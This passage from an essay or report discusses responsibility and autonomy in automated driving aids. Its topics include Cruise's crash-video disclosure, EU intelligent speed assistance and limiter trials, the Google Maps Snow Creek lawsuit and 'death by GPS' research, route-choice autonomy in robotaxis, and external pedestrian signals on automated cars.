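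These records are in some ways much better than a driver's testimony. They show to within a few hundredths of a second when the software ordered the car to brake, which no driver could recall so precisely. Delegating the driving can produce more evidence about a crash but leave most of it with a company that may have to pay because of what it shows.

The authorities therefore depended on what Cruise chose to show them. When the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, Cruise first presented a version from six, without the lower front views that showed the impact and pull-over most clearly. It uploaded the 45-second, nine-camera video only after officials objected. Even Exponent worked from data Cruise supplied and said it could not guarantee the material was complete. In Exponent's published report, much of the description of how the software judged collisions is blacked out.

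In his commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report, Dan Luu argues that Cruise was probably more open than most major technology companies would have been. If he is right, replacing Cruise's managers would not have solved the problem, because another company would have the same kind of records and similar reasons to be selective about what it disclosed. A regulator could instead require companies to hand over the original, unedited recordings of any collision with a person by a fixed deadline. Cruise could have met a short deadline, since the full video was available at 2:14 a.m., about eight hours before the company briefed NHTSA.

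## Advice on speed: the European Union's speed assistant

Unlike Cruise's robotaxi, most new cars still have a driver on board to correct them. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the speed limit and reacts when the car exceeds it. Britain was opting out of the rule, but nearly all cars sold there would have the system anyway, according to The Irish Times' *Could drivers become too reliant on new speed warnings and limiters?* (2024).

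### How the car works out the limit

A camera in the windshield reads road signs, and satellite positioning locates the car on a digital map of speed limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) describes this combination as the most reliable but doesn't require it. A sign that shows a number takes precedence over the map, which may not include new roadworks.

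To be approved, a system must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90 percent of a test drive of about 400 kilometers, and at least 80 percent of the distance on each of three road types. It must also recognize a clearly visible new sign within two seconds of passing it. The manufacturer must maintain the required accuracy for 14 years and offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years.

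The system may ignore the weather, the time of day and whether the car is towing a trailer, and assume the most common conditions. In France, where the standard motorway limit drops from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, a car may therefore keep showing 130. If the system cannot determine the limit, it must notify the driver and put a question mark beside any estimate it displays.

### Informing, nagging, resisting and preventing

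Speed assistance can put very different amounts of pressure on a driver.

| Degree of pressure | What the car does | How the driver can still speed | Position in the EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Displays the limit | By ignoring the display | Required whenever the car exceeds the limit |
| Nagging | Flashes the limit, then makes a sound or vibrates the accelerator | By putting up with the warning | Permitted |
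| Resisting | Makes the accelerator push back, or reduces engine power | By pressing harder | Permitted |
| Preventing | Holds the car to the limit whatever the driver does | Not possible | Not permitted, because the driver must be able to override the system |

Carmakers can choose a system that warns speeding drivers or one that makes it harder for them to speed, and The Irish Times expected most to choose a warning with a flashing light and a sound. The light must start flashing within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit. The sound follows after six seconds if the car is barely over the limit, but after three if it is at least 30 percent over (65 km/h or more in a 50 km/h zone).

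The sound may last no more than five seconds, so that it doesn't annoy drivers. It doesn't start again until something changes, such as the car slowing to below the limit or entering a zone with a lower one. Someone who drives steadily through a town at 65 may therefore hear only one short warning. If the car warns only by pushing back on the accelerator, it can do so for up to 20 seconds.

Reducing the power is the strongest form of assistance the rule allows. The car must settle at the limit or up to 5 km/h below it, and may not decelerate at more than 3 meters per second squared, about a third of the acceleration of gravity. The driver can override this by pressing the accelerator harder. A carmaker may not require the driver to push the pedal to the floor, though drivers can choose that setting.

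Drivers can also switch off the warnings or the whole system, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. Previously, according to Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů*, drivers chose whether to have an audible warning at all. Now a driver who turns the system off because of a silly warning doesn't have to remember to turn it back on, but one who never wants it must turn it off on every trip.

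Some carmakers make the assistant easier to switch off than others. Auto.cz reports that in some cars the driver only has to hold down a steering-wheel button, while The Car Expert describes others that put the control several layers deep in a touchscreen menu. The EU rule requires only that switching the system back on take no more steps than switching it off, so drivers of two compliant cars can face quite different pressure to leave it on.

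Some carmakers have separately capped their cars' top speed permanently, as Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) reports. This prevents some speeding, but a cap of 180 km/h, for example, does not stop a driver from speeding in a village.

### Seventy-nine drivers with a limiter they could override

In *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits*, Oliver Carsten, a professor at the University of Leeds who led much of the British research, distinguishes three versions of the speed assistant. An advisory system warns the driver, a voluntary one holds the car to the limit unless the driver deliberately overrides it, and a mandatory one makes speeding impossible. The EU requires cars to have a speed assistant, but not one that is mandatory in this sense.

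The Leeds researchers tested the voluntary version in four trials, in which 79 people each drove a car fitted with the limiter for six months (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007, *Overall Field Trial Results*). The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor.

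While the limiter was on, people drove a significantly smaller share of their distance above the limit on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. On 60 mph roads, bends and traffic already kept most drivers from speeding, and they covered too little distance in 20 mph zones for a reliable result. The limiter reduced very high speeds much more than average speed.

The effect mostly disappeared once drivers no longer had the limiter. In the last month, the drivers as a group sped about as much as they had in the first, although they said they intended to speed less and reported fewer violations. Drivers' own accounts of their speeding are evidently a poor substitute for a record of it. The result also gives little support to the idea that a few months of assistance will teach drivers to control their speed without it.

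Drivers overrode the limiter most on 70 mph roads. Overriding was more common among men, among younger drivers, and among people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed. Lai and colleagues conclude that the drivers who most need the system tend to use it least.

Which drivers leave the limiter active matters a great deal for safety. Suppose 80 moderate drivers cause 40 percent of the harm from speeding and 20 fast drivers cause the other 60 percent. If the moderate drivers leave the limiter active 90 percent of the time and the fast drivers 30 percent, it is active for 78 percent of their combined driving time but covers only 54 percent of the harm (0.9 × 40 + 0.3 × 60).

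The trials may even have understated the problem, because the researchers turned away volunteers with convictions for offenses such as drunk driving, or with more than two accidents in the previous three years. Such people might well have overridden the limiter more than the drivers who took part.

After the trials, 54 percent of participants said they would have the system in their own car if using it were voluntary, and 56 percent approved of making all drivers use it. A driver who keeps to the limit may worry about an impatient driver behind, and would worry less if that driver's car had a limiter too.

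### Predicted savings

Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, predicted that fitting every British vehicle with a simple system that made speeding impossible would prevent 20 percent of accidents that cause injury and 37 percent of fatal ones. They predicted that a version that also responded to traffic and weather would prevent 36 and 59 percent, respectively.

These predictions are for systems that prevent speeding, so they don't apply to a five-second sound in a new European car. An advisory or voluntary system should prevent fewer accidents, since the most dangerous drivers can keep speeding. The predicted reduction is larger for fatal accidents because lower speeds make crashes less severe as well as less frequent.

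*Implementation Scenarios*, a report from the same British project, predicted that the benefits of speed assistance would be 1.8 to 3.0 times the costs if it were left to the market, and 2.8 to 4.8 times if the authorities promoted it. The largest predicted savings were on 30 mph roads, followed closely by 40 mph roads, which suggests that pedestrians and cyclists would gain a good deal.

The EU rule required carmakers to report how often drivers switch the system off and override it, and called for an assessment of the different forms of feedback by the end of 2025. The EU plans to review its vehicle safety standards in 2027, according to ETSC (2026), a European road safety group.

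### The wrong limit at the wrong moment

In 2026 Thatcham Research, the British test center, published results from driving three cars about 4,500 miles. It measured the share of the distance over which each car showed the right speed limit, as the EU test does, and how often each car showed the right limit when it changed. The figures come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

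| Car | Right by distance | Right when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures can differ widely because most driving is between changes. Suppose a car passes 40 changes in the speed limit over 100 kilometers, misses 10 of them and corrects itself each time after half a kilometer. Its advice is wrong for 5 kilometers, or 5 percent of the distance, but at a quarter of the changes. A driver needs the advice most at a change, such as the edge of a village, so the second measure better reflects how useful the advice is.

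The cars sometimes showed limits that don't exist on British public roads, including 5 mph and 100 mph. Such a reading is harmless on a display, but the car may brake or accelerate sharply if adaptive cruise control uses it to set the speed. Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham says their systems represent about 10 percent of those in new cars (Autocar, *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*).

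Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that these errors are why people turn the system off. They are probably one reason, but in a survey by Which?, a British consumer organization, most people who had disabled speed assistance said they didn't need it. By contrast, half of those who had disabled lane-keeping assistance found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

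Both explanations may be right, because careful and careless drivers experience the warnings differently. A driver who never exceeds the limit hears only false alarms and so has good reason to think the system useless, while one who speeds every day hears mostly accurate warnings and may dislike them for that reason. Better cameras and maps would win back the careful driver but would do less to change the speeder's habits.

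Better accuracy could also make people depend on the system more. While the limiter was on, most of the Leeds drivers relied on the feel of the accelerator instead of the speedometer. This mild form of automation complacency is harmless unless the car misses a sign and the driver, feeling no resistance, enters a 30 zone at 50.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, is starting to test assistance systems over about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, Autocar reports. It previously used a 60-mile drive and a test track. Carmakers want good ratings, so the longer tests may make these systems more accurate sooner than a change in the law would.

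### Smids's case for compulsory speed adaptation

The philosopher Jilles Smids argues in *The Moral Case for Intelligent Speed Adaptation* that the law should require warning and limiting versions of the device in all cars. He starts from the fact that drivers often speed and so put others at unacceptable risk. He argues that preventing this harm justifies requiring the device, just as it justifies making speeding an offense. His argument doesn't depend on protecting drivers from themselves, so it avoids the usual objection that such a requirement is paternalistic.

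*Need for speed?* defends a limiter that, with few exceptions, makes it impossible to exceed the speed limit. The argument relies on a general principle about products that people use illegally. One condition of the principle is that regulating a product's design would significantly reduce the harm its users do to others, which is plausibly true of cars. The harder question is whether the state may make a law impossible to break merely because it may punish people who break it.

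One objection is that a limiter could put drivers in danger, and the Leeds participants did feel at greater risk when overtaking or keeping up with fast traffic. Their concern about overtaking is reasonable, because a car held to the speed limit takes longer to pass. If a car must gain 60 meters on a truck doing 80 km/h where the limit is 100, overtaking takes about 11 seconds and 300 meters of road at 100 km/h, but about 5 seconds and 180 meters at 120 km/h.

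Smids accepts that a limiter may add some risk and replies that drivers should bear it to reduce the risk to others. Another fair reply is that nobody should begin to overtake if they can do it safely only by speeding. But if an oncoming car appears halfway through, its occupants are in danger too, and they haven't agreed to bear that risk. A limiter would therefore have to prevent more danger of other kinds than it created during overtaking. It very probably would if the predictions by Carsten and Tate are even roughly right.

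### User autonomy and emergencies

Choosing a speed is one of Michon's tactical decisions, so a limiter reduces user autonomy in the sense of deciding about one's own movements. But it barely affects the driver's wider goals, because the driver still decides where to go and does the rest of the driving. After using the limiter, the Leeds drivers were less likely to believe that speeding would get them there sooner, but they believed more strongly that it would make them feel good. Giving up that pleasure is a real loss for some people, but it hardly outweighs a pedestrian's safety.

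In IIHS's *With the right mindset speed limiting technology can be liberating*, a commuter describes driving around Washington, D.C., with a speed limiter. IIHS is a safety institute funded by American insurers. The commuter had feared becoming a "rolling roadblock" but found the fear exaggerated. However, he had chosen to try the device, and someone forced to use it might not find it liberating.

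Emergencies are a better reason to keep an override. If a man is driving his injured daughter 15 kilometers to a hospital, going at 130 km/h instead of 100 saves him about two minutes. For most injuries that isn't worth the danger to other road users, but for a few it could decide whether she lives. A court could excuse him for speeding, but a limiter without an override would stop him from speeding in the first place.

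An override could cover these cases without making speeding easy. The driver might press a button to lift the limit for ten minutes, and have to explain the trip if the police asked. This would discourage everyday speeding more than having to press the pedal harder does. The EU rule would have to change, because it forbids the system to keep data on particular cases of speeding beyond what it needs to work or what other vehicle rules require.

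The Thatcham results are a stronger argument against removing the override now. If a car misreads a motorway's speed limit as 5 mph and the driver can't override it, everyone behind is in danger. A cap at a country's highest speed limit would avoid most of these errors, because the car would need to identify only which country it was in. But it would do nothing on 30 mph roads, where the British project expected the largest savings.

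The autonomy objection is weaker if the car controls its own speed, because software has none of the personal interest that a driver can claim in deciding how fast to drive. The Straits Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* reports that a Swedish transport authority has recommended voting against a Europe-wide rollout of Tesla's supervised self-driving software unless Tesla disables the software's ability to exceed speed limits. The supervising driver could still take over in an emergency.

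### Limiters for convicted speeders

In 2025, Virginia and Washington State passed laws that require or allow speed limiters for some drivers with serious speeding or reckless driving records. Virginia lets a court order a limiter instead of suspending a license. Washington's law takes effect in 2029. According to *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* (Jervis, 2026), police in Britain caught more than 270,000 people in a year driving over 40 mph in 30 mph zones, and campaigners there want something similar for repeat offenders.

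Compelling these drivers to use a limiter is much easier to justify than compelling everyone. They have already shown that they are a danger to others, and a court has heard their side. If the alternative is losing their license, the limiter also leaves them with more freedom, because they can still drive to work. The Leeds results add a practical reason, since people who intend to speed are the least likely to leave a voluntary system on.

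Smids's argument applies to more drivers than these laws do, because it rests on the risk that speeding imposes, and a first-time speeder can kill someone too. A law for convicted speeders doesn't cover those the police haven't caught. It may also miss a convicted driver who borrows his brother's car, and it can burden a wife who has never had a ticket but shares a car with her convicted husband. These problems would be a good argument for limiters in all cars if the limiters were accurate. Until they are, limiters for convicted speeders, with some provision for emergencies and wrong readings, seem a reasonable compromise.

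Employers can also require drivers to use speed assistance. An employer owns the vehicles and may have to pay for crashes, so it can reasonably set conditions for drivers, as it does with seat belts. In *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026) studied 13 commercial fleets. Those that used active speed assistance largely found that it could meaningfully reduce speeding, but fleets that chose to install the system probably already favored it.

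In a 2025 survey cited in IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), more than 60 percent of American drivers said they would accept audible and visual warnings, and about half said they would accept a system that slowed the car. But European experience suggests that some will change their minds after a month of false alarms.

### Who answers for the advice

The EU rule states that the driver is "always responsible" for obeying traffic law, and describes the system as a best effort. The owner's manual must explain this. But the rule governs the approval of cars, so it does not by itself determine who has to compensate an injured person.

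Suppose a car misses a 30 km/h sign outside a school and keeps showing a limit of 50, and its driver hits a child at 48. If the sign was in plain view, the driver is to blame for not reading it, because the display is not meant to replace looking at the road. If a branch covered the sign, the driver has a much better excuse, and the authority that failed to trim the tree may share the blame. The manufacturer could reasonably be held responsible for the error if it had let the car's accuracy fall below the required standard, or had known for months that its cars misread this kind of sign.

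The manufacturer's share of responsibility should grow as the car moves from informing the driver of the speed limit toward preventing him from exceeding it. A car might misread a motorway limit as 50 km/h and cut its power, and a truck might then hit it from behind. The driver could have pressed the accelerator harder, but might have needed a second or two to understand what was happening. If the car had no override, the driver could not have prevented the slowdown, and it would be unfair to hold him responsible for the car's speed.

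Ignoring correct advice usually makes a driver more blameworthy. A driver who was warned at 65 km/h in a 50 zone can hardly say that he didn't know the limit. If his car had misread the limit at a quarter of the places where it changed, he had some reason to doubt the warning, but that was a reason to look for a sign rather than to keep driving at 65.

It may be hard to prove that the driver got the warning. The restriction on keeping speeding data protects drivers from constant surveillance by their own cars, but it also means there may be no record of a warning given an hour before a crash. The rule exempts event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash. That data can show how fast the driver was going, but it may not show whether the car had given the correct speed limit.

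## Advice on route: from navigation to a car that follows its own directions

A driver can check a speed warning against the next sign, but often can't check a route without driving it. On September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home in Hickory, North Carolina, using directions from Google Maps, when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge into Snow Creek and he drowned. A year later his family sued Google for negligence, as Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

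### The bridge over Snow Creek

The bridge had washed out in a flood in 2013 and nobody had repaired it, according to NewsNation's *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death*. The family says Google Maps still showed the road as passable. Paxson was new to the area and had never been to the house where the party was. It was about 11 p.m. and raining, the road had no lights, and there was no barrier in front of the 20-foot drop.

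According to the family, a Hickory resident had reported the missing bridge through the app's "Suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 and again that November. Google confirmed that it had received the reports and was reviewing them, but the map didn't change. The family says the app was still directing drivers to the missing bridge in April 2023, six months after Paxson's death.

The suit names the road's private owners as well as Google, according to *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement by the family's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky. The family accuses the owners of leaving the bridge in ruins for years without a proper barricade. Gilbert's *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow* (2023) reports that Google was reviewing the suit about a week after the filing. No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported since, so the family's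 account remains untested in court.

If that account is right, the owners neglected the simplest safeguard, a barricade, which would have protected every driver, including those without a phone. But their failure doesn't excuse Google, which had its own warning two years before the crash. Google could stop sending people over a bridge that has been reported missing while it checks the report. It might object that it receives many suggestions, some of them mistaken or malicious, and can't close a road whenever somebody asks. But even if nine out of ten such reports were wrong, the result would be some needless detours.

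People who know about a mistake on the map often can't correct it themselves. Residents of Wingate, another North Carolina town, told WSOC-TV in *‘Man could have died’* that Google's directions had sent an ambulance up a dead-end private road, and that neighbors had repeatedly tried to get the road off the map. When the station's reporter tested the directions, they still used that road.

### 158 accidents in the news

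Such accidents are common enough to have a nickname, "death by GPS", but Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) found no official record of them. For *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, they turned to newspapers instead, as public health researchers do with other rare events. They searched a database for English-language stories published since 2010, removed opinion columns and duplicate reports, and were left with 158 incidents. Two researchers trained in geography and computer science classified the incidents after a test on 40 articles showed that they largely agreed.

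The incidents killed 52 people. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and in 51 of these (57 percent) a single vehicle hit something such as a wall, a guardrail or a low bridge. Single-vehicle collisions made up only 15 percent of a sample of all crashes reported to the American police. In another 31 incidents, people got stuck or stranded. Others went a long way in the wrong direction, like the skiers who wanted to go to La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived in Plagne, 715 kilometers away.

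The researchers could identify what had gone wrong with the technology in about 120 cases.

| Problem | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong information about a road, such as its surface, width or clearance height | 64 |
| Unclear spoken instructions or display | 18 |
| A wrong route preference, or one whose consequences the driver couldn't see | 18 |
| The wrong destination, through a similar name or a misplaced address | 15 |
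| A missing or wrong feature on the map | 5 |

In the largest group, the map included the road but lacked an important fact about it, as in Hickory. Lin and colleagues suggest that companies leave a road out of their networks until they know at least its surface and clearance height, and that routing software account for the weather and the type of vehicle. Route preferences can be dangerous too. A Canadian couple who chose the "shortest" route through rural Nevada ended up on a little-maintained road, where they were stranded for 49 days and the husband died.

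Distraction contributed to 21 of the incidents in which the 52 people died, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Perfect directions would not have prevented that death. The sample is also skewed, because newspapers tend to favor fatal accidents and 97 percent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries. It may also miss some deaths, since a driver who dies alone may leave no sign that he was following directions. The study is therefore better evidence of how these accidents happen than of how often they do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that navigation devices have probably also saved many lives.

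### When trust becomes over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. Paxson probably didn't over-rely on his phone, because in the dark and the rain he had little evidence that the bridge was gone. Lin and colleagues mention a Belgian driver who had more evidence of a mistake. The driver set out for a nearby train station and ended up in Croatia, after passing road signs in several languages.

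Many cases fall somewhere in between. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area, "so I just thought it was okay". Where the researchers could tell, 78 percent of the incidents involved people outside their home region. That may be partly because people use navigation more away from home, but strangers also have less local knowledge to check a route against.

Their trust makes some sense. Suppose an app gives a dangerous direction once in 100,000 times, and the road ahead looks odd to the driver in 90 percent of those cases but also in 2 percent of the safe ones. Then only about 1 in 2,200 odd-looking roads is dangerous. The driver will nearly always be right to go on, and with every safe trip he may take odd-looking roads less seriously, much as drivers grow complacent about automated steering. But slowing down until he can see the road surface takes only seconds, so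 a 1-in-2,200 chance of driving into a creek is reason enough to do it.

### Does navigation weaken spatial memory?

Someone who knows an area can catch a bad route, so it would matter if navigation apps gradually eroded that knowledge. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They used detailed questions to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested how well the drivers found their way through virtual mazes without GPS.

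In one maze, 12 paths led from a central platform surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. The paths came in pairs, and participants learned which path in each pair had an object at the end. The researchers then paired the paths differently. People who had learned where a path lay relative to the landmarks could still choose correctly, but those who had learned to "go left at the pyramids" tended to choose the wrong path.

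People with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first of these trials (a correlation of −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks in a second maze (−0.26). These correlations account for only about 5 to 7 percent of the differences between people. Lifetime GPS use had no clear relation to how quickly people learned either maze.

About three years later, 13 of the drivers returned. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined more on several measures, such as drawing a map of the maze. Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS use probably caused the decline. They argue that if poor memory had led people to use GPS, the heavier users would have rated their own sense of direction lower, but those users did not.

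That argument works only if people can judge their own sense of direction, and these participants apparently couldn't. In one maze, their ratings were unrelated to their performance. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes after the researchers changed the pairs. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions because so few people returned. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes research on navigation aids and unaided navigation as scarce.

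People may remember less about places they don't have to pay attention to, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. A better memory would hardly have helped Paxson, because he was visiting the house for the first time. The effect could matter more to people who let an automated car take them everywhere, because they have even less reason to look out of the window.

### From recommending a route to driving it

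A driver who distrusts an app's directions can stay on the main road. Fossa thinks an automated car greatly reduces this freedom because it drives the route itself. He also thinks riders benefit, because they can reach an unfamiliar hospital without worrying about a wrong turn and avoid traffic jams they couldn't have known about.

The causes Lin and colleagues identified suggest what would change. Unclear instructions would stop mattering, since no human would have to interpret them. But wrong information about roads would matter more, as the researchers point out, because the person who might have noticed the error would no longer be steering. The car's sensors would have to detect it instead, and at night they might well do better than a driver, so an automated car would not necessarily have gone into Snow Creek.

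Driverless cars don't always follow a safe route. Waymo paused its service in San Antonio after an empty car ended up in a waterway, according to a photo caption in WSOC-TV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Whatever the initial cause, there was nobody in the car who could have turned it around.

Responsibility for a bad route would shift too. Google can argue that a driver must look where he is going, just as the EU's rule on speed assistance leaves the driver responsible for his speed. If a driverless taxi had carried Paxson onto the bridge, its operator could hardly have made that argument, because Paxson would have been a passenger.

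### Danaher's three conditions

Fossa uses the philosopher John Danaher's three conditions of autonomy to examine what a rider gains and loses. Rationality is the ability to choose suitable means to one's ends. Optionality is access to an adequate range of options. Independence is freedom from unwanted coercion, interference and manipulation. Danaher thinks that software that makes recommendations threatens optionality and independence more than rationality.

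Rationality may still be a problem for a rider who wants to avoid an area she thinks is unsafe. The car may be much better than she is at finding the fastest route, but if its software considers only time, it serves only part of her goal, which is to arrive quickly without going through that area. Her options depend on whether the car offers at least one route around the area, however many others it offers. Her independence is probably intact, because the software only lacks information about what she wants and nobody is using the route to influence her.

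If the car takes her past an advertiser's shop, independence is the main problem. Suppose a taxi company's software values each minute of a passenger's time at 25 cents. A direct 18-minute route costs $4.50. A 20-minute route past the shop costs $5.00, but the shop pays the company 60 cents for it, lowering the cost to $4.40. The software therefore selects the longer route, and the screen may well show it as the best one.

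The rider still reaches her destination and loses only two minutes, so the longer route hardly harms her rationality. It reduces her options only if the screen hides the direct route. But the company has chosen her route to serve somebody else's interest without asking her, which would be objectionable even if both routes took 18 minutes. Fossa, borrowing a term from Danaher, warns that such practices could lead to "algorithmic micro-domination", in which software interferes with people's choices in many small ways.

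Her agreement would change this. If the screen offered her a ride that was two minutes longer and a dollar cheaper because it passed a shop, she could reasonably accept.

### Settings for a preferred route

An obvious remedy is to let riders set their own criteria. Fossa considers an interface in which they could rule out certain roads and accept or refuse advertising. If the public knew which roads had digital monitoring, riders who cared about privacy could avoid those too.

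He objects that preferences change with the situation, and his example is a rider who avoids an unsafe area except in an emergency. Someone may also accept routes based on her shopping habits, but not when she is late for work or went shopping the day before. If she were driving, she would make these exceptions without thinking, and no list of settings can cover them all.

This problem is more serious for some preferences than for others. If advertising is off unless a rider turns it on, at worst she misses a shop she might have liked. With the unsafe area, a mistake in either direction can be serious, because the longer route delays her on the way to the emergency room and the shorter one may frighten her at two in the morning.

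At the start of a trip, the car could tell her that avoiding the area would add nine minutes and ask whether she wants to avoid it today. She already knows that she is in a hurry, so she doesn't need to have predicted it when she chose her settings. Asking about every street would defeat the purpose of delegating the route, but the car could ask only when a saved preference would add more than, say, five minutes. This would deal with most of Fossa's examples, but it wouldn't help a rider who changes her mind halfway because a street looks deserted. She would need to redirect the car during the trip.

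Fossa concludes that engineers will probably never remove all of the mismatch between riders and route planners. He is probably right, but human taxi drivers also misjudge what their passengers want, and passengers put up with this because they can say "not this way". How easily a rider can correct the car matters more than whether its first choice is always right.

A rider's own route setting also differs from a company's policy. If a taxi company marked a neighborhood as unsafe and sent all its cars around it, residents and shop owners there would lose visitors because of a judgment they had no chance to dispute.

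Fossa assumes that riders own their cars and notes that shared cars would need separate discussion. One difference is that a taxi company may profit from its choice of route. If it charges by the minute, it earns more from a slow route, and people have long complained that human taxi drivers take slow routes for this reason. A fixed price agreed before the trip would remove that incentive, but the company could still have an incentive to sell detours to advertisers.

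### Routes that help other people

Sometimes there are good reasons not to give a rider her preferred route. Suppose 100 cars can take either a highway, which always takes 20 minutes, or a back street, which takes 10 minutes plus a tenth of a minute for each car that uses it. If all the riders want the fastest route, they will keep switching to the street until all 100 cars are there and the trip takes 20 minutes. If a traffic authority sends 50 cars along the highway, those cars still take 20 minutes, but the other 50 take only 15. Nobody is worse off than before, but everyone on the highway would rather be on the street.

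Fossa mentions such benefits, and lower energy use, as reasons why autonomy may sometimes have to come second. He also warns that central control of traffic could make surveillance easier and create cybersecurity risks. The riders on the highway are worse off so that other travelers benefit, but a public authority can explain the rule and vary who gets the faster road, so that everybody gains over time. An advertiser's detour gives riders nothing in return unless they get a lower fare.

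Authorities can also rule out routes for safety. In November 2026 Waymo suspended all its freeway rides in the United States after California banned its cars from interstate highways, WSOC-TV reports. The suspension left Waymo's passengers with fewer options, but the ban was public and applied to all of them.

### Is a route too minor to matter?

Alan Rubel and his colleagues, whose view Fossa discusses in a footnote, doubt that a misguided route poses much threat to anyone's agency. They argue that navigation systems greatly expand what people can do, that an occasional unwanted route is a small restriction in comparison, and that route planning doesn't affect significant parts of a person's life.

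This argument is convincing for most trips. The rider has chosen where to go, the possible routes usually differ by only a few minutes, and bus passengers don't feel oppressed because they can't choose their streets. In the European report's two senses of autonomy, the rider loses a little control over her movements but gains time for things she cares about more.

Fossa replies that people sometimes have important reasons to prefer a particular route. A woman may want to avoid the street where a violent former partner lives, and a man who has given up drinking may want to avoid a certain bar. If the bar can pay for cars to pass it, the company has a financial reason to learn which passengers are likely to be tempted. The general usefulness of automated routes doesn't justify this, just as a bank's usefulness wouldn't justify taking a few cents from each account.

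These cases give riders a claim to see the route before the car sets off, to refuse it without explaining why, and to know whether anyone has paid to have it chosen, though they don't give riders a reason to plan every trip themselves.

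## Telling people where to go: pedestrian signals and an evacuation robot

Unlike a rider who dislikes a car's route, the man at the hospital curb who sees a lighted sign to cross did not order the car. He may have only a second or two to decide whether to rely on the sign, and he has no driver to look at. *Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), cites a study in which 84 percent of pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers.

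Engineers have proposed replacing the driver's glance or wave with lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car. Researchers call such a display an external human-machine interface, or eHMI.

### "I am stopping" and "walk"

Some displays report what the car is doing or about to do, and others instruct the pedestrian. "I am stopping" describes something the car controls. The software has already planned the stop, which is why ISO (2018) expected automated cars to communicate their intentions more reliably than human drivers do. "Walk" is good advice only if the whole crossing is safe, which depends on any van in the next lane, any cyclist coming up beside the car and how fast the pedestrian walks. The car controls none of these and may not detect them all.

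In 2018, ISO therefore advised against having vehicles tell other road users what to do. It pointed out that vehicles did not currently do this, and mentioned campaigns in Israel and Sweden against waving pedestrians across. Several accidents had happened there after drivers waved schoolchildren into the road. The drivers meant well and their own cars were no danger to the children, but they had not realized that other cars were speeding through the next lane.

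An instruction is also a larger delegation because the pedestrian may stop looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at 1 crossing in 50 a vehicle that isn't going to stop is approaching in the next lane. A man who looks for himself fails to notice it 1 percent of the time, so he steps in front of a vehicle once in 5,000 crossings. If he relies on a "walk" sign, he looks less carefully and fails to notice it 30 percent of the time. The software detects 95 percent of these vehicles and withholds the sign when it does, so he steps in front of one about once in 3,300 crossings. He is less safe with the sign than without it, even though it is wrong at only 1 crossing in 1,000. The software would have to detect nearly 97 percent of the vehicles for him to be as safe as before.

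The result is different for someone who judges traffic badly. Without the sign, a child who fails to notice the vehicle at 10 crossings in 100 will step in front of one at 1 crossing in 500. With the sign, her risk falls to 1 in 1,000, even if she stops looking altogether. The case for instructions is therefore strongest for people who find crossing hardest, though a child who learns to obey signs on cars may be slower to learn to judge traffic.

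The line between reporting and instructing isn't always clear. Some brake lamps of the 1910s had the word STOP on the lens, according to ISO's 2025 guidance. The word described what the car was doing, but the driver behind could just as easily take it as an order.

### What the standards bodies recommend

In 2018 the industry had no standard for how automated cars should signal, and companies were trying very different displays. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) describes a Ford screen above the windshield that blinked in various ways, and Drive.ai vans in Dallas with English text on their sides. Text can be precise, but a child who can't read or a visitor who doesn't know the language won't understand it.

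ISO's 2025 guidance is much more detailed than its 2018 report, but it is meant to support a future standard. It describes the need for these displays on cars as still under discussion and says research suggests that they will help in certain circumstances. Toyota, whose safety research center contributed to the guidance, emphasizes that a vehicle's movement can also communicate and might make some of the hardware unnecessary.

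Braking early and noticeably has an advantage over lighting a lamp, because a braking car is already giving way, while a lamp can light up on a car that keeps going. ISO's 2018 report called motion the most certain means of communication a driver has. But children in particular find it hard to judge an approaching car's speed, and automated cars may not slow down the way people have learned to expect human drivers to.

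A United Nations task force is drafting something more modest, a regulation for blue-green marker lamps that would show only that a car is driving itself. A draft from June 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, would have the lamps come on automatically and forbid switching them by hand. A September proposal would keep the light steady. It lists public acceptance, traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles as reasons for the lamps, and does not mention guiding pedestrians. A later working draft, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, covered only vehicles fitted with the lamps and tentatively left room for prohibiting the lamps.

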